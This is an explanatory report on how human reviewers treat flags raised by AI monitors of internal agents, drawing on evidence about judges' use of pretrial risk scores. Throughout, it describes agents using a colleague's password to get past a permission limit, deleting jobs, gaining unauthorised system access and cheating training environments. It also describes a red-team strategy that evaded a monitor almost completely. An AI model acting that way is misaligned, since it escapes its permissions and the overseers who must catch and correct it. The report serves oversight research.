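# How human reviewers respond when an AI monitor flags another AI system

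## How AI monitors hand cases to people, and how courts use risk scores

AI developers give a growing share of their internal work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing code, running experiments or moving data. An agent may misread its instructions, work around a restriction or conceal what it has done, and agents produce far more records than people can read. Developers therefore use a second AI system, called a monitor, to check those records. The monitor flags whatever looks suspicious, and a person decides whether there is a real problem.

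The value of the arrangement depends heavily on the reviewer. A reviewer who accepts every flag adds nothing to the monitor's verdict, and one who dismisses most flags can let real misbehaviour through. Almost nobody has measured how often reviewers accept or dismiss flags. The closest field evidence comes from courts in the United States, where judges have for years received computed risk scores for defendants but have been free to depart from them.

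### From the agent's action to the reviewer's decision

Suppose an employee asks an agent to repair a failing program. The agent lacks permission to open a file it needs, so it uses a colleague's password that it found elsewhere on the system. A person ought to see this part of the task's transcript, which records the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes an offline monitor, which reads the transcript after the agent has acted. This is too late to prevent the use of the password, so the monitor can only help people discover it, repair the damage and make a repeat less likely.

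Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview described such a pipeline in detail. Whether a monitor reads a transcript depends on where the agent was running. One monitor read only what the agent wrote. It covered all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, and 5% of the outputs elsewhere that combined such reasoning with signs of tool use. Another monitor also read the prompts. It covered 25% of the exchanges in which common agent software used a tool, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and everything the output-only monitor had flagged. A long task consists of many exchanges, so even a 25% sample is likely to include at least one of them, but a short task in an unusual set-up could easily be missed.

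A monitor typically gives each case a suspicion score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more innocent work. Changing the monitor can have a similar effect. When Anthropic let its prompt-reading monitor reason in writing before giving a verdict, the monitor caught more of the planted misbehaviour in most of the company's tests. It also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, compared with 0.3% for the earlier version. The two rates come from different periods of use, so the new monitor may not account for the whole rise.

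Most of these flags never reach a person. A second automated stage removes common false alarms, and for the prompt-reading monitor it discards 95% of what the first stage flagged. At those rates, 10,000 monitored exchanges would produce about 100 flags, and five would remain after the second stage. A tool then summarises the remaining transcripts and brings around 30 summaries a week to a researcher's attention, so the reviewer sees a machine-written summary of a case first.

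Because real misbehaviour is rare, this kind of filter spares reviewers a lot of unnecessary reading, but they can't correct its mistakes when it drops a case they should have seen. Anthropic tested the filter by adding five transcripts to a day of ordinary traffic. The transcripts came from an internal exercise in which people had imitated a misbehaving agent. The filter surfaced four of them. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but there were also two failures in real use. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs on a shared cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the later stages never surfaced them. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

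The remaining transcripts go to researchers in AI control, the field that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. These researchers read on the order of 50 transcripts a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, cites about the same number from the company's later report, which covers February to July 2026.

The reviewer of the password case can now escalate it, which means judging it real enough to investigate or act on, or dismiss it as a false alarm. At Anthropic, an escalated case goes onto the company's internal messaging system, where staff decide how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. A transcript can therefore contain real misbehaviour and still not be investigated, so a count of cases acted on would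 understate the number of flags that reviewers believed. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misaligned models.

OpenAI's published numbers are similar in scale. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. That is roughly 45 alerts a week, from fewer than one transcript in ten thousand. Many came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the defences, so reviewers had fewer unplanned cases than that each week. By September 2026 OpenAI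 was listing "universal monitoring of full trajectories including chains of thought" among the precautions around its model GPT-6 Astra.

The same division between machine and person appears when a developer searches old records, because at large volumes people can judge only the cases that machines leave over. While investigating incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude, not a person, reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents that the company already knew about.

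### What a customer's reviewer receives

Reviewers inside a developer can open the whole transcript, but outside companies that build products on OpenAI's models get much less from the alert itself. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. The customer's software may first receive only an identification number, which it can use to retrieve the alert. The alert's "reason" field contains a category description or is empty. To find out what happened, the customer's staff must match the alert to their own records and compare the agent's actions with the task they assigned.

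OpenAI says a flag shows only that the actions need review, not that the user broke a rule or the agent disobeyed. The monitor can also miss problems. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* suggests that customers give a person a way to inspect what the agent did, such as a screen for the end user. That reviewer may have no training in AI safety and may have been waiting for the agent to finish.

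Dismissing such a flag does not return things to how they were before it. Stopping a request does not undo earlier actions, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has ended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar approach in Anthropic's own safety tests, where a classifier watches for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In both systems, the monitor can act before a person reviews the case.

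### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Courts offer a comparison because judges are experienced professionals, their decisions determine whether people go to jail, and the law lets them disagree with the score. Courts also keep records, so researchers can compare years of scores with the decisions judges made after seeing them.

A judge must decide soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, with or without conditions such as supervision or money bail, or keep the defendant in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a number computed from the defendant's record that predicts missed court dates or new arrests. One well-documented example is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed in 2013, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*. The foundation's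 researchers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions to pick the nine factors that best predicted what defendants did after release, according to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

All nine describe the defendant's age, the present charge or past dealings with the courts. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, in its explainer *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), lists them:

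- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates from longer ago
- an earlier sentence to incarceration

The PSA predicts three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. It uses a different set of factors for each. A pending charge counts towards all three predictions, whereas a missed court date from more than two years ago counts only towards the prediction that the defendant will miss another.

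Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, set out how the calculation runs. The tool gives each factor a whole-number weight and converts the weights into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, with 6 the highest risk. For violence it gives only a yes-or-no warning. (The PSA's own documents call this warning a flag, but it predicts a future arrest, while a monitor's flag concerns something an agent has already done.)

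A matrix then converts the two scores into a recommendation. It is a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box, which local officials choose. Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, also gives the expected success rates along the edges. A defendant who scores 4 for missing court and 5 for new arrest has an expected 73% chance of appearing and 55% chance of staying free of arrest, and is assigned Level 2 of three. The City of New Orleans matrix puts the same pair of scores near the top of five risk levels, and a warning for violence raises the defendant one more level.

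The two matrices recommend different actions for the same risk, although both use scores from the same formula. A judge who departs from the recommendation may accept the prediction and object only to the local policy. Similarly, a reviewer of AI transcripts might agree that an agent used a password without permission and still think the matter too small to pursue.

In the Calaveras grid, the county expects 65% of defendants to appear even at the top score of 6 for missing court. A judge who assumed that every defendant with a 6 would miss court would therefore be wrong about most of them.

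What counts as a recommendation has changed over time and varies from place to place. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, excludes detention from the matrix. Federal and state law determine who is eligible for detention, and judges use the matrix only after deciding on release. New Jersey's framework, which Yacoby and colleagues reproduce, comes with instructions that recommend "no release" for a murder charge regardless of the scores. When a study measures how often judges follow recommendations, the departures it counts may therefore be about jail in one state and about the frequency of check-ins in another.

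None of these systems binds the judge. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court, in its *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024), calls the matrix an additional tool and tells judges that they will still decide based on the circumstances of the arrest, their knowledge of the law and their discretion. The official guide says judges should also weigh factors such as the severity of the charge, what prosecutors, defence lawyers, victims and witnesses report, and the defendant's job, family and housing. Much of this is private information, meaning relevant facts that the human can see but the algorithm does not use. As an example of when such facts matter, the guide describes a person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence and scores very low. It also advises local officials to limit exceptions, because too many would leave the rule with little effect.

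Judges see more of the basis for a risk score than OpenAI's customers see for an alert. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print the defendant's result on each of the nine factors in every report, along with the three predictions, and forbids combining the predictions into one number. A judge can see that a high score rests on, say, two missed hearings, and can ask about them. An alert that contains only a category or an empty field gives the reader no specific facts to ask about.

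### Agreement, override and over-reliance

In both settings a machine gives a verdict and a person then decides, so four combinations are possible.

| | The person acts on the case | The person does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine signals a problem** (a flag, or a high-risk recommendation) | Agreement. The reviewer escalates; the judge detains or imposes strict conditions. Over-reliance, if the person has accepted a false alarm. | Override. The reviewer dismisses the flag; the judge releases the defendant on easier terms than recommended. |
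| **The machine signals no problem** (silence, or a low-risk recommendation) | Override. Somebody raises a transcript that the monitor passed; the judge is stricter than recommended. | Agreement. The transcript goes unexamined; the judge releases the defendant. Over-reliance, if the person has accepted a wrong all-clear. |

An override is a decision against the machine's recommendation, whether or not that decision is right. Over-reliance means accepting the machine's verdict when it is wrong, including when the machine fails to flag something it should have. Selective override means overriding much more often in one direction than the other, or in some kinds of case than in others. An example would be a judge who departs from one recommendation in four, nearly always to be stricter.

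Reviewers can agree with a machine without being influenced by it. Deference is how much seeing the machine's verdict moves a person's decision towards it, so measuring it requires a comparison with people who haven't seen the verdict. Suppose reviewers who don't know about the flags escalate 30 of 100 flagged transcripts, and similar reviewers who do know escalate 50. The deference is the difference of 20. A company's log would contain only the 50 escalations, so it couldn't be used to work out how many the reviewers would have made without the flags.

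The biggest difference between the two settings, shown in the bottom row of the table, is which cases the person sees. A judge sees every defendant who comes to court, whatever the risk score, and can be harsher or more lenient than the recommendation. A reviewer normally sees only the transcripts that the monitor flags, so the only way to override the monitor is to dismiss a flag. A reviewer who is too confident that unflagged transcripts are fine never sees the cases that would reveal the mistake.

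Monitors do miss some cases. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline, and the prompt-reading monitor caught approximately 0% of attempts that used the best strategy from that exercise. Other cases are not monitored at all. According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes sub-agents that ran outside all monitoring, including one that deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff learned of it.

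People sometimes examine what a monitor has passed. While assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by searching for specific text, or by other methods that did not depend on a model's score, and they reported few important misses. Employees can also come across an AI's misbehaviour while working. In the disclosure that IT Brief UK covered, OpenAI stated that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is only limited reassurance, because employees may notice only the blatant cases, which a monitor is also most likely to catch.

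Anthropic has reported that its reviewers in some cases dismissed correct flags from its AI monitors as false positives. The company uses monitors to watch agents at work, but these flags concerned training environments, which the monitors check for exercises that a model can pass by cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and every flag needed a human decision. It later found that the wrong dismissals had left flawed environments in training longer than they should have stayed. Anthropic gave no count, and judging a training exercise differs from judging an agent's conduct, so the episode shows only that such errors happen. The company has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should prevent some wrong dismissals but may also push reviewers towards accepting false flags.

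## Three predictions about what reviewers will do with a flag

Anthropic's wrongly dismissed flags leave open whether reviewers more often trust a monitor too little or too much. Researchers who study automation, courts and AI law disagree about how people respond to a machine's verdict. Some expect people to accept it, others expect people to follow it when that suits them, and lawmakers have largely assumed that people will correct it. Little of this work concerns AI monitors, so applying the arguments to flags takes some interpretation.

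### Reviewers will accept the monitor's verdict

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic version of this argument about industrial plants, where operators watch over an automatic process and take control if it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare emergencies. A more advanced system can therefore make the operator's role more crucial while giving the operator less practice at it.

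Bainbridge thought that knowledge of a process develops only through use and fades without it. She worried that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skills. AI developers could face the same problem. Researchers learn what harmless but odd behaviour looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary transcripts, and a successor who reads only flagged ones may never learn it. Operators also needed a feel for what the plant was doing at that moment, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript from an unfamiliar project starts without a similar feel for what the AI was doing.

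Attention is a separate problem. Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators won't closely check a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For AI oversight, this argument applies mainly when the monitor raises no flag, since a flag at least gives the reviewer something to look at.

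Bainbridge's most serious objection applies to flags too. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more information by more precise criteria than a person can, the person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. A monitor might connect an agent's remark early in a long transcript with an action hundreds of steps later, and a reviewer with ten minutes may be able to say only that the connection sounds plausible. Her remedy was to have the computer use methods the operator could follow, at a speed the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. An operator who disagreed with a decision could then find the step where the disagreement began.

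*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains acceptance mainly through attention. Complacency, or checking a machine too little, arises when people's manual tasks compete with the checking for their attention. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of examining the facts oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no signal.

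According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. If they are right, using specialists as reviewers, as Anthropic does, offers less protection than one might expect.

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, applied this concern to law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot make the corrections the policies require, and that the promise of correction makes governments more comfortable adopting faulty tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say. Green wants agencies to have to show that any proposed human oversight works, and submit their case to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. An AI developer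 could make the same mistake by tolerating a weak monitor because a person reads its flags.

Green has also discussed a task similar to flag review. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he told the Financial Times in 2025 that the people who oversee automated decisions, such as bans on Gmail accounts, have many cases and little time. They may also not be good at judging which bans are right.

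In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to present-day agents, summarising their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests the user stops paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. Seeing the agent's answer first also anchors the user's judgement. And because the user does less of the underlying work, they lose the skill needed to spot errors.

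They add that weak oversight can reinforce itself. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and a tired person may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. The model then learns to produce more of it. The same could happen to a monitor if a developer retrained it on the decisions of reviewers who accepted nearly every flag, because its false alarms would be labelled as correct.

One reply is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. This answer is weaker for flags, because a reviewer can read a finished transcript step by step without having to keep up with a running process. Mitchell and colleagues also think better working arrangements would help, such as having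 people record a judgement before they see the machine's and planting known errors to test whether people catch them.

Their argument also does not establish which decision a tired reviewer would make. A tired user who approves an agent's request lets the agent carry on. After a flag, that would mean dismissing it, so the same fatigue could lead reviewers to disagree with the monitor. The prediction that reviewers will accept flags is most convincing where escalating takes less effort than dismissing, for example where a reviewer can pass a case to colleagues with one click but must write a justification to close it.

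### Reviewers will use the flag when it suits them

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. These operators avoided the automation they were supposed to rely on, rather than becoming complacent about it.

*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compared criminal courts with online newsrooms and described a gap between what managers intend an algorithm to do and what staff do with it, which Christin called decoupling. Staff limit the algorithm's influence by dragging their feet, criticising it openly or gaming it. In a court, staff can game a risk assessment by adjusting the inputs until the score matches what an official already thinks.

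Brayne and Christin (2021) trace such resistance in police forces and courts to fears that the tool will take the skill out of the job and that managers will use it to watch the staff. They argue that an algorithm moves discretion to less visible places without removing it. By this reasoning, if a developer told its reviewers to escalate every flag above a certain score, those who disliked the rule would still use their own judgement, perhaps in how they described a case or how long they left it waiting.

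Habit is a simpler explanation. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who studied Kentucky's use of risk scores in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), told The Intercept (2020) that judges there "were going back to their prior ways". A judge who has set bail for twenty years already has a way of deciding, and a new risk score doesn't remove it. Reviewers of AI transcripts have had much less time to form habits, but they could form them quickly if they saw the same kinds of flag every week.

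Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, suggest that people may also depart systematically from a recommendation because they want something the score does not measure. For example, a judge may believe that young people deserve leniency even though youth raises their predicted risk.

Workload and public criticism matter too. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, where a pretrial hearing typically takes about five minutes. Judges must handle long lists of cases with few resources. The law requires them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions, and they may face public anger if a release ends badly. Esthappan argues that they use risk scores selectively to cope with these pressures, for example by citing a score to justify a harsh decision.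 A score cited in court may or may not have changed the judge's mind.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction behind it. In her model, a judge weighs the chance that a released defendant will miss court or commit a crime against the downsides of a bad release and of detention. A recommendation could change the judge's estimate of that chance. It could also make a bad release less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation.

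As an invented example, suppose a judge puts the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, rates the downside of that outcome as 10, and rates the downside of setting money bail as 1.5. Leniency then has an expected downside of 2 (20% of 10), so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to be lenient halves the blame for a bad outcome, the expected downside of leniency falls to 1, and the judge does not set money bail, even though the judge still estimates the defendant's risk at 20%.

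Albright used a policy change in Kentucky to distinguish between the two theories. Judges there could already see risk predictions when a June 2011 policy added recommendations based on them. If recommendations only inform judges, adding them should have changed nothing. If they also shield judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom the policy recommended release without money bail.

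Fear of blame probably makes reviewers more likely to escalate a flag. If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the agent later does serious damage, the developer's records will show that the reviewer ignored a warning, whereas escalating a false alarm only wastes some colleagues' time. Reluctance to hold up a colleague's project may favour dismissal, and so may workload, especially if each escalation brings the reviewer more work. Which pressure is stronger would depend on the company.

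Self-protective escalation would look just like automation bias in a company's records. Changing reviewers' incentives without changing the monitor is one way to tell them apart. If managers began to criticise needless escalations and reviewers promptly dismissed more flags, fear of blame would be the better explanation. Reviewers who escalated because they trusted the monitor should change their behaviour much less.

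The rules around a decision also affect how freely people can follow their own preferences. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes sentencing in Virginia, where a ticked box tells the judge that a low-risk offender is recommended for a sentence other than prison. The state counts the judge as complying with its guidelines whether the judge follows that recommendation or gives the ordinary guideline sentence, and it asks for no written reason for either choice, so nobody reading the file can tell whether the judge thought about the score. A company that recorded only "escalated" or "dismissed" would likewise be unable to tell whether its reviewers had thought about a flag.

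This view also has a weakness, because one can explain almost any override after the fact by some habit or pressure. It counts as a prediction only if it specifies the pressure and the direction of its effect in advance, as Albright's model does.

### Reviewers will correct the monitor

The more hopeful view is based on reviewers having access to information that the monitor lacks. In the earlier example, an agent used a colleague's password, and nothing in the transcript showed that it had permission. The reviewer can ask the colleague, and may learn that she had agreed to it that morning or that the password belonged to a test account set up for agents. A reviewer who dismisses the flag for either reason has corrected an error that the monitor couldn't have avoided from the transcript alone.

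Lawmakers and courts rely widely on this idea. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing on the understanding that they would weigh it against other information and not let it decide the sentence. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) notes critically that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. The idea appears in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state legislation.

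Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed version. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, and requires their makers to design them for effective human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains its purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system.

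Article 14 explicitly names automation bias and requires that overseers be in a position to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Legislators therefore knew about the first prediction and thought that awareness, together with good design, could counter it. Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that instructions do not prevent automation bias directly challenges the reliance on awareness.

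The Act requires more than awareness when a system identifies people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. A face match resembles a flag, since both are machine signals that can start an investigation. The Act sets no similar rule for most other high-risk systems. A monitor that checks a developer's own agents does not obviously fall into any high-risk category, so Article 14 is useful here mainly as a statement of what lawmakers expect people to be able to do.

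It is too early to tell whether they manage it under this law, because its high-risk duties have been postponed. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

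Green, a critic of this approach, says it assumes that people have the power to override the algorithm, that explanations help them understand it, and that they weigh its advice sensibly alongside everything else they know. The second assumption may not hold for OpenAI's customers, since the alert they receive can have an empty "reason" field.

Gaube and colleagues defend oversight more cautiously, distinguishing three levels of success. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person must recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The hardest is synergy, in which people override the wrong outputs and trust the right ones, and may do better with the AI than either would alone. A reviewer who catches some false alarms has achieved error detection, but may lose the benefit by also dismissing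 real cases.

How well reviewers detect errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can spot them and whether the available remedies work. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Their version of the third prediction is therefore that reviewers will correct the monitor if they have enough time, knowledge and authority, and if they can get the facts that would expose its mistake.

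People who have private information may not use it well. A judge may learn that a defendant has a steady job, which is relevant to whether the defendant will return to court, but may also be swayed by the defendant's manner in a hearing of a few minutes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, ask whether bail judges' overrides add valuable private information or bring back human biases and mistakes. The second and third predictions differ most on this question, since both expect people to override the machine.

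### Measuring the differences

Researchers need to know which flags were correct to tell whether deference helps or harms. If seeing the flag makes reviewers escalate more real cases but no more false ones, the flag is helping them. If escalations of real and false cases rise equally, reviewers are probably following the flag whether or not it is correct.

The direction of overrides is harder to observe when reviewers see only flagged transcripts. A developer could mix in some transcripts that the monitor passed and see whether reviewers raise concerns about them.

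A reviewer's overrides show knowledge only if they are right more often than random dismissals from the same set of flags would be. Suppose 80 of 100 flags are false alarms. A reviewer who dismissed 50 at random would, on average, be right about 40 of them. That 80% accuracy looks impressive, but the reviewer would also have dismissed 10 of the 20 real cases.

The views differ on explanations because an explanation can help a reviewer check a verdict or just make the verdict more persuasive. A reviewer can look up whether "the agent opened the file with another employee's password", but "the agent's behaviour is consistent with deception" gives them nothing to look up. The test is whether explanations help reviewers tell real cases from false alarms or only make them agree with the monitor more often.

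| What to measure | Reviewers accept the verdict | Reviewers override selectively | Reviewers correct the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in decisions when the flag is shown** | Large, for real cases and false alarms alike | Small or short-lived, unless following the flag saves work or avoids blame | Large for real cases, small for false alarms |
| **Direction of overrides** | Few overrides in either direction | Mostly in one direction, towards less work, less blame or the reviewer's own aims | Whichever way the monitor errs: dismissing false alarms, and raising missed cases if reviewers see them |
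| **Accuracy of overrides** | Close to chance, because reviewers have lost the skill or stopped checking | Close to chance on average, because reasons other than accuracy drive them | Clearly better than chance, most of all where reviewers have relevant private information |
| **Effect of explanations** | More agreement, whether the flag is right or wrong | Little change, or a ready-made reason for a decision the reviewer already favoured | More agreement with correct flags and more dismissals of false ones |

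## Whether risk scores change what judges decide

The three predictions differ on how much people change their decisions when they see a machine's assessment. Testing them requires comparable cases in which the decision-maker did not see it, and these are scarce once a court has adopted a risk score for everyone. Courts in Wisconsin and Utah made the comparison possible by withholding the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score, from judges in a random half of cases. Kentucky and Virginia introduced their tools statewide all at once, so their evidence is weaker, but it covers a longer period.

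### Dane County: showing the score in half of cases

At the first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. A person given a signature bond only has to sign a promise to return to court, while a person given cash bail must deposit money before going free.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for every case. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up.

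The first results covered 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA (74.8%) and 705 of the 948 cases with it (74.4%). A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, from 4.3 percentage points fewer signature bonds with the PSA to 3.5 points more. These figures alone don't show that the PSA changed how often the judge gave signature bonds.

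*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of nearly the same data by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, gives a different impression. It measured how often the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points.

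Both results can be true because the changes went in opposite directions. If the two groups had the same mix of recommendations, about 3 cases in every 100 moved from a signature bond to cash bail and almost as many moved from cash bail to a signature bond, as the PSA recommended. These changes cancel out in the total number of signature bonds but add up in the count of agreements, so the 5.6 points are the better measure of deference.

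The final results were in the same direction. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the PSA's recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 58% received signature bonds without the PSA and 45% with it. Cash bail of up to $500 made up nearly all of the difference.

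*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the county's matrix recommended a signature bond in ordinary cases only if the scores for new arrest and for missing court were both below 5. A 5 for new arrest was therefore just high enough to lead to a cash bail recommendation.

The first analyses cover a single judge, who may not be typical. When the PSA was withheld, this judge still sometimes saw some of the facts that go into it, such as earlier convictions, so the comparison does not capture the full value of that information. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the PSA when the judge did, and some of the effect may have come through their arguments, which could make the PSA's direct effect on the judge look larger than it was.

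Measuring whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions is harder, because nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to get around this. The cases with and without the PSA should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when the PSA is available, needless cash bail must fall by the same amount.

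In the first year's counts, people who got a signature bond and then committed a new offence made up 22.4% of cases without the PSA and 21.3% with it. People who got a signature bond and did not reoffend made up 52.4% without it and 53.1% with it. Bonds that ended in a new offence therefore fell by 1.1 points, and needless cash bail fell by 0.7 points. Together, that is about 2 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, but the margin of error is about 7 in either direction. The full analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement.

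The final results also showed no change in what defendants went on to do. New offences occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The PSA may have been poor at sorting people by risk in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have had little influence on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one. A tool can change decisions without changing outcomes, so someone who looked only at outcomes would miss judges' deference to the tool.

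### Utah: judges deciding from a file

The Utah trial resembles transcript review more closely. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges in four counties made the first decision about release and bail by reading a file online, without a hearing or any input from the defendant or either side's lawyers. The file contained the charges and a sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and judges could search online criminal records. For a random half of defendants, the judge also received the PSA.

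The data cover 9,855 first arrests. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA risk score and 23.6% when they did. That is a rise of about 5 percentage points, or nearly 30% in relative terms. A simple calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 7 points for the rise.

Splitting the cases by PSA recommendation shows which cases the change came from. Every case had a recommendation, even when the judge did not see it. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures.

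| What the PSA recommended | Released without cash bail, PSA withheld | Released without cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Release without cash bail** | 20% | 28% |
| **Something stricter** | 15% | 16% |
| **All cases** | 18% | 24% |

Almost all of the effect came from cases where the PSA recommended release. When it recommended something stricter, judges were already requiring cash bail from about 85% of defendants, so they had little room to become stricter.

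Utah's judges released about 40% more of the defendants whom the tool recommended for release when they saw the recommendation, although they still required cash bail in 72% of these cases. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that judges ignored the tool. Similarly, reviewers who dismiss 70% of flags may still be deferring to the monitor if they would have dismissed 85% of the same transcripts without it.

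Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised overall agreement with it from about 42% to 48% of cases in Utah. This is very close to the 5.6-point rise in Dane County, even though the judge there tended to be more lenient than the PSA and the Utah judges were much harsher. Both effects are far too small to fit the view that people simply accept what a machine tells them, but the Utah study included so many cases that its result is very unlikely to be chance.

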